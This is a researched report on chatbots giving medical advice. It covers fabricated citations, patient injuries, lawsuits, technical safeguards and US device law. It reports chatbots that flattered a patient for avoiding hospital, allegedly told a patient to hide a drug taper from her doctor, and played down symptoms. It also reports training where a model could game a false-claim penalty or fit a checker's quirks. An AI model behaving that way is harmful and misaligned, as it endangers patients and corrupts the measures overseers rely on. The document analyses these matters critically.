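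Large consumer health sites such as Healthline and WebMD also print the name of a medical reviewer on many of their articles. A named reviewer has a reputation to lose and is more likely than a general editor to notice bad advice, such as telling a pancreatic cancer patient to cut out fat. But medical review mainly tests whether the advice makes sense. A doctor could approve a sensible sentence about childhood asthma without discovering that the paper cited for it does not exist, and readers can't tell from the reviewer's name whether anyone checked the citation.

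Outside assessment offers more assurance than a publisher's own promise. In Britain, the Patient Information Forum, a membership body for organisations that produce health information, awards a quality mark called the PIF TICK. To use it, an organisation must show assessors that its process for producing information meets set criteria, such as using evidence and involving patients. The mark covers the process, so a certified charity could still publish a leaflet with a false reference if a writer didn't follow it. An older international mark for health websites, the HONcode, ended when the foundation behind it closed in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release.

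Newsrooms depend more on professional habit. The Association of Health Care Journalists in the United States asks members, in its statement of principles, to be vigilant in choosing their sources. This guidance works only if an editor gives the reporter time to follow it.

The best evidence for these safeguards is what reporters did after publication. Kennard and Manto asked the listed authors, checked the journal issues and searched for exact titles, and they caught seven invented papers that a government commission had missed. Boulware found the thimerosal reference because he wanted to compare a strong conclusion with its data. An editor could do these checks before publication without special software. Automated screening, which some journals are adopting, could find missing titles faster but would probably have accepted all three replacements in the table above.

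It is much harder to say how often such checks prevent errors. Failures make news, but no one outside the newsroom hears about an invented study that an editor removes from a draft, so the public cases can't show whether medical review or a quality mark reduces the number of fabrications that reach readers. To find out, researchers would need to count fabricated references in certified and uncertified health information, much as Topaz and colleagues did for journals, and have clinicians check a sample of the claims that cite nothing.

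## Have patients been harmed?

Doctors have documented a poisoning that followed a chatbot's answer, and people who sued OpenAI in 2026 blame ChatGPT for a near-fatal blood clot, a mental health crisis and two deaths. But nobody has publicly traced any of these harms to an invented study or guideline. The actual or alleged advice in these cases would have been bad regardless of what it cited.

Invented evidence can injure a patient only if the patient sees it, believes it and acts on it, and the action is harmful. Often this doesn't happen, since a pharmacist may refuse a request, a relative may object, or the false detail may make no difference. The fabricated papers in the rosacea study would probably have hurt nobody, because the advice that cited them was largely correct.

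### Seeing, believing and acting

Patients have many chances to see invented evidence. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports a survey in which health and wellness was the most common subject among people who use AI for personal guidance. How often those people receive an invented study is unknown, because the fabrication rates in earlier sections come from questions that researchers asked, and the chatbot companies hold the records of real conversations.

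In one experiment, people believed false medical answers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online health platform and the rest by GPT-3. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into accurate and inaccurate ones, but the participants didn't know this. They could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors', and they rated even the inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers. They also said they would be likely to follow the inaccurate advice. GPT-3 is obsolete, and people may be more careful about their own bodies than about a stranger's question. But newer models write more fluently, which should make their errors harder to spot.

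Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that people trusted chatbot answers with citations more than those without, even when the citations were random. Their study, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), compared answers with no citations, one or five, using both relevant and random citations. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. The questions weren't specifically medical, but the result supports Peng and Feng's suspicion that the mere presence of a source can reassure a reader.

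Most of the evidence about whether people act on AI answers comes from what they report. Gallup found that 14% of recent users said they had skipped a visit to a provider because of AI information. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary, and Gallup did not follow up to see whether anyone got worse.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-documented injury is a case that doctors published in *Annals of Internal Medicine Clinical Cases* in August 2025. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a 60-year-old man was reading about the health effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and found only material about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet instead.

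He consulted ChatGPT and later told his doctors he had read there that bromide could replace chloride. He bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common ingredient in sedatives and other medicines, but it builds up in the body and interferes with nerve cells. US regulators removed several forms from over-the-counter drugs in the 1970s and 1980s, and bromide poisoning, called bromism, became rare.

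The man came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood test seemed to show too much chloride, which he had stopped eating, because bromide in his blood had distorted the measurement. The doctors searched the medical literature and consulted Poison Control before they diagnosed bromism. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, puts his bromide level at 1,700 milligrams per litre. The top of the normal range is 7.3, so his level was more than 230 times the limit.

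In hospital he was very thirsty but suspicious of the water that staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. They gave him fluids, electrolytes and an antipsychotic drug. He could tell them about ChatGPT only after his mind cleared. He also described acne, insomnia and poor coordination, all of which fitted the diagnosis. The doctors tapered the antipsychotic over three weeks and discharged him, and he was stable at a check-up two weeks later.

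The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know what he asked, what answer he got, or whether he used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

If the man's account is right, the chatbot gave him a true chemical fact without its context. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, and the doctors thought the answer probably referred to cleaning. The case involved no invented study, so a reference checker would have found nothing wrong. Much of the experiment was the man's own doing, including the idea of eliminating chloride, but a chatbot that had asked whether he meant in food might still have stopped him.

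In October 2026 Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question, along with the five health questions that people most often ask AI. None repeated the bromide error. He judged the answers good but found omissions that a reader would not notice. The result is encouraging, but it is one writer's test of a mistake that had been in the news for more than a year. The chatbots may have avoided it because their training text or search results included the case, just as several chatbots began answering correctly about bixonimania after journalists exposed the hoax.

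An earlier case report, *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (2024), describes a patient who was treated late for a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain because he relied on the chatbot's wrong diagnosis. Again, no invented source was involved. The accounts of more recent injuries below come from court filings and have not been peer-reviewed.

### Good answers that people could not use

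In the bromide case, both the question and the answer lacked context, and a large experiment suggests that chatbots commonly fail this way. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), describes a study in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios. They had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

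| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than the control group and were somewhat worse at naming a relevant condition. Most of the relevant medical knowledge in the models therefore did not reach the people using them.

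The transcripts show that participants often left important symptoms out of their first message. The models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but usually among other suggestions, and many participants did not include it in their final answer. Small differences in wording could also change the advice substantially. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but only one got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

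When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with simulated ones, played by another model, the results did not predict how real people would do. Developers who rely on medical exams or benchmarks of written conversations to test their models can therefore miss the failures that matter most to patients. Invented evidence would not explain the human participants' results, because the models usually identified the right condition.

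The models were from 2024, and the participants were acting out a story rather than describing their own pain. Newer chatbots may ask better questions. Some errors also came from the models rather than the users, since the tested models alone chose the right level of care only a little more than half the time.

A second *Nature Medicine* study points to the same weakness in a newer product, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 different conditions, for 960 responses. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies. Because this study also used written cases, it measured wrong advice rather than injuries. Scott Winters's lawyers cite it in a lawsuit alleging that this kind of advice harmed a real person.

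### Scott Winters and the blood clots

Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations and quotes at length from his conversations with GPT-4o. It presents only his side of the case, and his lawyers chose the quotations.

Winters had been ill since 2022 and had seen several doctors who he says largely dismissed his symptoms. He began using ChatGPT in June 2024. That October, when he asked about numbness in his thigh, ChatGPT advised him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers say this advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer and more personal. By March 2025, ChatGPT was drawing up a dosing schedule for two supplements.

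On 8 June 2025 he became so dizzy that he had to stop in the middle of a sermon. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. Two days later he was too dizzy to stand. He lay on the floor and photographed the distance to his chair, and ChatGPT told him how to scoot back to it. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave".

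On 13 July he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots blocked arteries in his lungs. Hours earlier he had asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it had replied that this was very likely "not something dangerous". He survived but needed intensive care and inpatient rehabilitation.

His doctors attributed the embolism to lack of movement, which would make the advice to stay in the recliner a possible cause of the clots. They also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. In that case, he was already ill before he began staying in the recliner, and the chatbot would mainly have delayed the diagnosis. Winters stresses the delay, saying in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that ChatGPT misattributed serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks. A court would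 also have to consider that trained people saw him on 8 June and did not suspect a clot.

Winters makes eight legal claims. In four, he argues that GPT-4o was a defective product that came without adequate warnings. In the others, he accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, unfair business practices and invasion of privacy, and Altman of personally taking over and rushing the safety work before GPT-4o's release. One of the licensing laws he relies on took effect in January 2026, months after his embolism, which may weaken that part of the case. He wants damages and a court order that would make ChatGPT refuse requests for diagnosis and treatment. He also asks the court to halt OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe.

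OpenAI's spokesperson replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice*, 2026). Winters's lawyers argue that the warning users actually saw, a short note that ChatGPT can make mistakes, was far too weak for a product that wrote treatment plans.

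His lawyers name no study, guideline or disease that ChatGPT invented. They use the word "fabricated" twice, both times in general passages about medical misinformation. Dysautonomia is a real condition, though one of his hospital doctors didn't believe he had it. But ChatGPT may have invented two figures. It indicated that his condition would not count as serious until he had had at least eight to ten more episodes, and it told him he was already doing "90%" of what a specialist clinic would recommend. The quoted messages give no source for either figure. If there is none, both are small examples of fabricated medical evidence, and the first could plausibly have kept him at home.

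### Medicines, doses and two deaths

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old Washington man, is suing OpenAI over advice about medicines. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that he went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He alleges that it helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. His central legal claim, similar to one of Winters's, is that OpenAI broke California law by advising him on treatment. A court can compare the doses in his chats with the drugs' labels, much as Kousar and colleagues did with painkiller questions. If some of the doses have no basis in any label or guideline, his may become the clearest case of harm from invented evidence.

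Less than two weeks after CBS News reported on Rosenthal's suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They say that she reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT designed the schedule for the reduction. They also allege that ChatGPT told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue it even when she had seizures, according to *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor") by גואטה (2026) on the Israeli news site ynet. OpenAI responded that its newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

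In May 2026, Leila Turner-Scott sued over the death of her son Sam from an overdose, which she blames on ChatGPT's advice about mixing drugs. She said the chatbot gave him false information and did not actively encourage him to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version he used was no longer available.

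No court had tried any of these four cases by early December 2026. Even if every allegation is true, the cases don't show how common such injuries are. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Winters and Turner-Scott's family, so the number of suits partly depends on which cases a few lawyers choose to take.

In most of the cases, as in the bromide poisoning, the patient could act without a prescription or anyone's permission. Nobody with medical training has to approve staying at home, stopping a tablet or eating a chemical bought online, so a bad answer can lead to an injury in few steps.

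### How anyone would know

ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates medical equipment and patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among its top ten health technology hazards for 2026. The ranking is an expert judgment, though news reports often present it as a finding about injuries. ECRI's engineers, scientists and clinicians propose hazards based on accident investigations, reports of problems and the organisation's own tests. They then weigh how severe, frequent and widespread each one could be, how hard it is to notice and how easily hospitals could prevent it. ECRI can therefore rank a hazard first for its potential to hurt many people without counting how many have been injured.

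ECRI's examples of chatbot errors include wrong diagnoses, unnecessary tests and invented body parts. In one of its own tests, ECRI asked a chatbot whether the pad that carries current safely out of a patient's body during electrical surgery could go over the shoulder blade. The chatbot approved the placement, which could burn a patient. That question would come from hospital staff, and ECRI's warning covers clinicians as well as the public. The ranking is good evidence that safety specialists take chatbots seriously, but we can infer little from it about how many patients have been harmed at home.

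Several databases collect accidents involving AI or medical products, but they all cover consumer chatbots poorly. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database mainly from news stories, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also gathers its cases from the news. Both are useful for finding examples, but they pick up dramatic lawsuits at once and rarely include injuries that no journalist hears about. The US Food and Drug Administration's MAUDE database has a stronger basis, because manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their medical devices. However, companies do not sell general chatbots as medical devices, so nobody has to file those reports for them.

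Hospital records are not much help either, because they can omit a chatbot's role. The doctors in the bromide case learned that their patient had used ChatGPT only because the patient recovered enough to mention it. A patient who dies or is embarrassed may never explain where the idea came from. In Winters's case, an occupational therapist recorded that he had relied on ChatGPT, but the doctor who rejected the dysautonomia diagnosis described it as "self-diagnosed from the internet". A search of doctors' notes for the word "chatbot" would miss that description.

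### More harm than the records show, or more good?

These gaps support the view that the known cases are a small part of the total. If one in a million of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week were seriously injured as a result, there would be 300 injuries a week, spread across the world and hard to pick out from other hospital cases. That rate is hypothetical, and the true one could be far lower or higher. The calculation shows only that the problem could be large even though only a handful of cases are public.

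Others point out that many people who ask a chatbot have no doctor to ask. OpenAI says that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and that people in underserved rural parts of the United States send nearly 600,000 health messages a week. Someone three hours from a hospital may have to choose between an imperfect answer and none. Benefits also go uncounted. If a chatbot persuades someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, the harm it prevented won't appear in any database or lawsuit.

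OpenAI's figures show demand, but not whether the answers made anyone healthier. Bean and colleagues' control group had the usual alternatives, such as a web search, and did at least as well as people with chatbots. On that evidence, people who already had internet access gained nothing on average from the 2024 models, though current models may do better. But people without a doctor have nobody to catch a chatbot's mistake, so poor access to care raises both the possible benefit and the possible harm.

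It is therefore reasonable to think that harm is under-reported, but too early to say whether it outweighs the good. To find out, researchers would have to give some patients a chatbot and leave others with their usual sources, then track who in each group got treatment in time and who got worse.

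## Which technical safeguards work?

Developers can try to reduce invented evidence while they train a model, while the model searches for sources, and after it drafts an answer. One method at each stage has fairly detailed test results, and each removed roughly 40% to 50% of the errors it targeted. The tests counted different errors, so the figures don't show how well the three methods would work together in a product.

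### Training that penalises false claims

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns to favour the kind that receives a higher reward. Baichuan-M3's developers wanted to penalise false claims by the Chinese medical model, but subtracting the share of false claims from the reward works badly. If an answer makes ten claims and two are false, the share is 20%. Adding ten true but useless claims lowers it to 10% without correcting either error. The model can also avoid the penalty by writing short answers that leave out what the patient needs.

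Baichuan's developers therefore grouped claims with the same meaning, so that repeating a true fact in other words no longer helps. They also made the penalty depend on how well the answer met its rubric:

total reward = rubric score − λ × weighted share of claims that failed the check

A claim fails if the checking program refutes it or can't confirm it. The multiplier λ is close to 0 when the rubric score is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. The table applies the formula to three answers in which a fifth of the claims fail.

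| Rubric score | λ | Penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | About 0 | About 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.97 | About 1 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

The model learns to give useful answers before the penalty for false ones takes effect. But a poor answer full of invented details receives almost no penalty, and the penalty may never apply to questions that the model never learns to answer well.

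| Model | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims neither confirmed nor refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 with the penalty | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The penalty cut refuted claims by almost half and lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. In a separate comparison, a simpler penalty reduced false claims about as much but severely lowered the HealthBench score.

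These results come from the developers' own checking program. The developers used a more thorough version for the test than for training, but the model may still have learned to write answers that fit the program's quirks. The training version found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found in the same answers, which left many claims unchecked. The program also weights each claim by how closely it matches a sentence in the answer, not by how dangerous an error would be. Invented references count as errors in the test, but the developers don't report them separately.

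The developers also compared the model's false claims with what it appeared to have learned. After the new training, 44.9% of the remaining false claims matched this apparent knowledge, a higher share than before. The developers call these "honest errors" and say they now predominate, although 44.9% is less than half. They conclude that the training taught the model to stay within what it had learned but added no new knowledge. Such training would therefore do little to stop the model from repeating an outdated dose it had learned as fact.

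Developers can also reward a model for admitting ignorance, as Kalai and colleagues propose. Baichuan's penalty does this only indirectly, because a model can avoid the penalty by leaving out a doubtful claim. Frequent refusals don't guarantee accuracy, as Claude Opus 4.8's results in the test of 26 models showed.

### The open web or a chosen library

Letting a model search greatly reduces fabricated references, but a model that searches the open web may base its advice on a low-quality page. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, 2025) tested whether restricting the sources helps. Three Perplexity models answered 130 questions drawn from American Academy of Neurology guidelines, half of them about patient cases. Each model answered every question four times with the open web and four times with the search limited to the websites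 of the academy and its journals. Neurologists rated the answers without knowing which system had written them.

| Model | Correct answers, open web | Correct answers, two chosen sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence, which searches its own index of medical literature, got 82% right. Answers from the basic Sonar model had half the odds of a higher rating if they cited at least one unprofessional source, such as a blog or news site. The strongest model showed no such effect, perhaps because it was better at ignoring weak pages.

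No system invented a meaningful number of sources, so the chosen sites improved the advice rather than the references. The two stronger models improved mostly on answers that had been incomplete or slightly inaccurate, while their share of plainly wrong answers hardly changed.

The test also favoured the chosen sites, because the questions came from guidelines published there. Masanneck acknowledges this and suggests repeating the test with European guidelines as the library. Patients may ask about anything from skin to pregnancy to a child's fever, so a consumer chatbot would need to pick the right library for each question. Masanneck proposes a program to do this but has not tested one.

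A very large library offers less protection. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare can search more than 35 million records in PubMed, according to the US law firm Epstein Becker Green. PubMed lists weak studies beside strong ones, and Topaz and colleagues found thousands of fabricated references in papers from its full-text archive. Claude's consumer subscribers can connect their laboratory results, health records and data from wearable devices. This data gives the chatbot more information about the patient, but not research that could confirm a claim about a treatment.

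### Checking one fact at a time

A developer can also have a model check its draft before anyone reads it. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built such a system around GPT-4o and a library of guidelines. It works in five steps:

1. The model drafts an answer from guideline passages that match the question.
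2. It splits the draft into atomic facts, the smallest statements that make sense alone. One example is "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer".
3. It retrieves the seven most similar passages for each fact and labels the fact true or false.
4. It rewrites each false fact and checks it again, for up to three rounds.
5. It rewrites the answer with the corrected facts.

Medically trained raters checked the results for 215 questions. The researchers had used the first set below to adjust the system, so the other three better indicate how it performs on new questions.

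| Question set | Questions | False facts the system caught | Answers that improved | Answers that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, for adjusting the system | 50 | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumour board | 40 | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

In total, about 41 answers improved and nine got worse. The system missed about half of the false facts in the last three sets, even though it had the relevant guidelines.

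The paper's summary gives more impressive figures, an 80% hallucination detection rate and improvement in up to half of answers. A different model, MedGemma 27B, achieved the 80% rate on questions that the researchers had used to make adjustments. On the real cases, GPT-4o detected 25% of the hallucinations, of which there were only about five. The improvement in half of answers was also on the real cases, which one scientist rated under a doctor's supervision. Four physicians working independently rated the second set, where 10% of answers improved. Vladika and colleagues attribute the difference to the real cases being harder, which left more to correct.

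Another weakness, which matters for patients' questions, is that the system accepts the question itself as a source. It does this to avoid rejecting true details about the patient that no guideline contains, but it might also accept an invented disease or a wrong dose mentioned in the question, although the researchers did not test this. A warning in the prompt, like the one that reduced such errors by a third in Mount Sinai's experiment, might help.

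Checking each fact uses about ten times as much generated text as writing the first answer, so it is slower and more expensive. A simpler method, "self-refine", may do as well with some models. The model criticises and rewrites its own draft without checking each fact against a source. On a test of how closely answers follow guidelines, GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4 to 26.5 with fact-checking and to 28.3 with self-refine. The two methods were about equal for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Fact-checking was clearly better for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, whose score rose from 20.2 to 24.6, compared with 21.0 for self-refine.

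Unlike self-refine, fact-checking can show the reader a guideline passage for each statement. The correct passage was among the system's top three choices 92% of the time. Vladika and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations much more when these were presented as separate claims with links to guidelines. This added trust could be harmful if readers assume the system has caught every error.

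A checker doesn't have to be a language model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses logical rules and numerical comparisons to check summaries of hospital records. On 3,786 statements, 89% of its positive verdicts were right, and it found 82% of the cases it was looking for. This task is easier than checking a chatbot's medical advice, because the patient's record contains the answer. Comparing numbers exactly would still help with doses, since Baichuan's program could treat slightly different doses as the same claim.

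### A simple reference checker

Checking a reference is simpler than checking a whole answer. The procedure below starts with a claim and the cited source's title, authors and identifier.

1. Look up the identifier. If it opens a record, go to step 2. If it doesn't, or the reference has none, go to step 3.
2. Compare the title and authors in the record with those in the reference. If they match, the source exists, so go to step 4. If they don't, go to step 3.
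3. Search for the exact title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If a publication has the same title and at least one of the same authors, go to step 4. If none does, report a probable fabrication and stop.
4. Read the publication and look for the claim. Report it as supported only if the text says the same thing about the same treatment, outcome and kind of patient.

Suppose a chatbot says that rosehip tea prevents migraine and cites a made-up paper, "Rosehip tea for the prevention of migraine: a 12-month randomised trial", with the PMID 41159599. That number belongs to Masanneck's test of search tools. Another chatbot makes the same claim but cites Masanneck's test, with every detail of the citation correct.

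| Step | Made-up trial with a real PMID | Real article on search tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifier | Opens a record | Opens a record |
| 2. Title and authors | Do not match | Match |
| 3. Title search | No match | Not needed |
| 4. Claim and text | Not reached | Nothing about rosehip tea |
| Result | Probable fabrication | Real reference, unsupported claim |

A checker that stopped after the first step would accept both references. The first three steps need only database searches, so a chatbot could run them before it displays a reference. The fourth step requires judgement, but a small model such as Med-V1 could make a first check against the abstract.

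A person should review the result before deleting a reference, because the databases miss some real guidelines and leaflets. The procedure would also have accepted the bixonimania preprint, and it doesn't check doses or recommendations that have no reference.

### What the developers say about their health features

OpenAI publishes the most detail about health safeguards, but mainly about the overall quality of answers. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, and a 71% fall from 10% to 2.9% would leave patients with a very different risk than one from 1% to 0.29%. The announcement doesn't mention invented references.

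OpenAI also asked physicians to answer health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. Other physicians compared these answers with those of several models and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's highest, including for accuracy. This is good evidence that doctors approve of the model's answers, but weaker evidence about its sources, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the raters looked any up.

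Health in ChatGPT opened to US users in July 2026 and can draw on their medical records and Apple Health data. OpenAI says that physicians tested it extensively before release, that it "can still make mistakes" and that people should verify important information. The company also warns that a connected record may list a medicine the person has stopped taking. The earlier version was a separate space within ChatGPT. Among people who had it, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside that space, so safeguards that worked only there would have missed most of them.

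OpenAI reports that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional. That benchmark seldom detected the wrong doses in Farrow and colleagues' experiment, so patients can learn little from a higher score about whether a model gives correct doses.

Anthropic says it designed Claude to include disclaimers suited to the context, acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to health professionals. Its usage policy requires a qualified professional to review outputs in high-risk medical uses before anyone finalises or distributes them (The Hacker News, 2026), but a patient reading an answer at home has no such reviewer.

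In 2025, Google said in *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up* that health summaries in its search results met "a high bar for clinical factuality". After the Guardian's investigation, a spokesperson told Gizmodo that Google's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that many were not inaccurate and were supported by high-quality websites. Google doesn't define "a high bar", so outsiders can't test the first claim directly. However, Agnoli and colleagues later found that the cited pages often did not support the summaries.

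The main outside test of ChatGPT Health, the earlier version of OpenAI's feature, is a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that assessed its advice rather than its references. Physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each written case was, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). Besides underestimating the urgency of more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health overestimated the urgency of 65% of the cases that needed no prompt care, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

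Digital Health Insights reports that in one case, ChatGPT Health correctly described signs of early respiratory failure but still advised the patient to wait. A fact-checker might have found no errors in the explanation. The chatbot was also nearly 12 times more likely to play down symptoms when the patient said a friend saw nothing to worry about, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns*.

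OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that it keeps updating the model. Both points have some merit, because written cases differ from real conversations and newer models have replaced the one tested. But OpenAI's own figures aren't enough to determine whether the problem remains. Repeating the outside test on the current feature could settle that.

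### What a patient can check in a few minutes

A reader with five minutes can best use them to check the claim they intend to act on. For a dose, the leaflet in the packet or a pharmacist is a better check than another chatbot. If the claim cites a study, the reader can find it through the link or exact title, confirm it is the one the answer named, look for the claim in the summary, and see whether the study covered people like them.

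Checking citations will expose most fabricated references and some unsupported claims. It won't reveal a false study posted online, a missing warning, or bad advice that cites nothing.

A doctor can catch some of those errors if the patient shows them the conversation. *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) reports that Jordan Dale, chief medical information officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, asks patients to do this. Dale says answers go wrong when patients leave out context. The conversation shows the doctor what the patient asked and left out, information that the doctors who treated the bromide poisoning never had.

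There is little direct evidence that disclaimers urging caution change what patients do. OpenAI said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), yet people ask it about symptoms and treatments every day. In the Gallup survey, more people had skipped a visit to a provider because of AI health information than strongly trusted it, so some people evidently act on chatbots' answers despite doubts. The survey didn't compare people who had seen a disclaimer with people who hadn't, so it can't show whether disclaimers have a small effect or none.

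A general disclaimer appears with right and wrong answers alike, so patients can't tell from it which sentence to check. A chatbot that checked each fact could instead mark the specific dose or statistic for which it had found no source. Researchers could test the two kinds of warning by randomly assigning people to see one or the other and recording who opened a source, called a pharmacist or changed their plans.

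## What do regulators and the law require?

A disclaimer can change which laws apply to a product, even though it may do little to change what patients do. Medical device rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain cover products intended for a medical purpose. Software sold for detecting skin cancer must therefore meet the safety rules for devices, but a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't have to, even if millions of people ask it about their moles.

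### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

US law defines a device as a product intended for diagnosing disease or other conditions, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The FDA, the US agency that regulates drugs and devices, illustrates this definition in its policy on medical apps with an app that switches on a small light. The app is a device if its maker promotes it to doctors as a light for examining patients, but not if the maker offers it for general lighting.

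The FDA can look beyond a company's stated intent to labels, advertising and statements by the company's representatives. It can also consider whether the company knows that people use the product for a purpose it never advertised. The table applies this test to three products.

| Product | Evidence about its purpose | Likely status in the US |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Many people ask it about health, but the company offers it for all kinds of tasks | Probably not a device, unless the company promotes it for medical use |
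| Health feature inside a chatbot | Its name, its access to medical records and the company's knowledge of how people use it point one way, and the disclaimer points the other | Disputed |
| Symptom-checking app | Its main function is to match symptoms with conditions | Often a device, though the FDA does not enforce its rules against simple checklists |

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that ChatGPT Health belongs under FDA control despite its disclaimer. They reason that diagnosis is part of its intended use because people will predictably use it to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor, and OpenAI chose a design that doesn't stop them.

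This reasoning would cover too much if it rested only on the missing barriers, because nothing stops people from diagnosing themselves with a search engine or a medical encyclopedia either. Martin and Peile's more persuasive point is that ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to a person's own records. A reader can look up high potassium in an encyclopedia but won't find what their own result means alongside their other tests.

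### The FDA's exemptions

In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that software advising on a patient's care must meet to qualify:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's records, peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines.
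3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A consumer chatbot fails the third condition because its user is a patient. The guidance states that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is a program that calculates an insulin dose from a diabetic patient's food, blood sugar and planned exercise.

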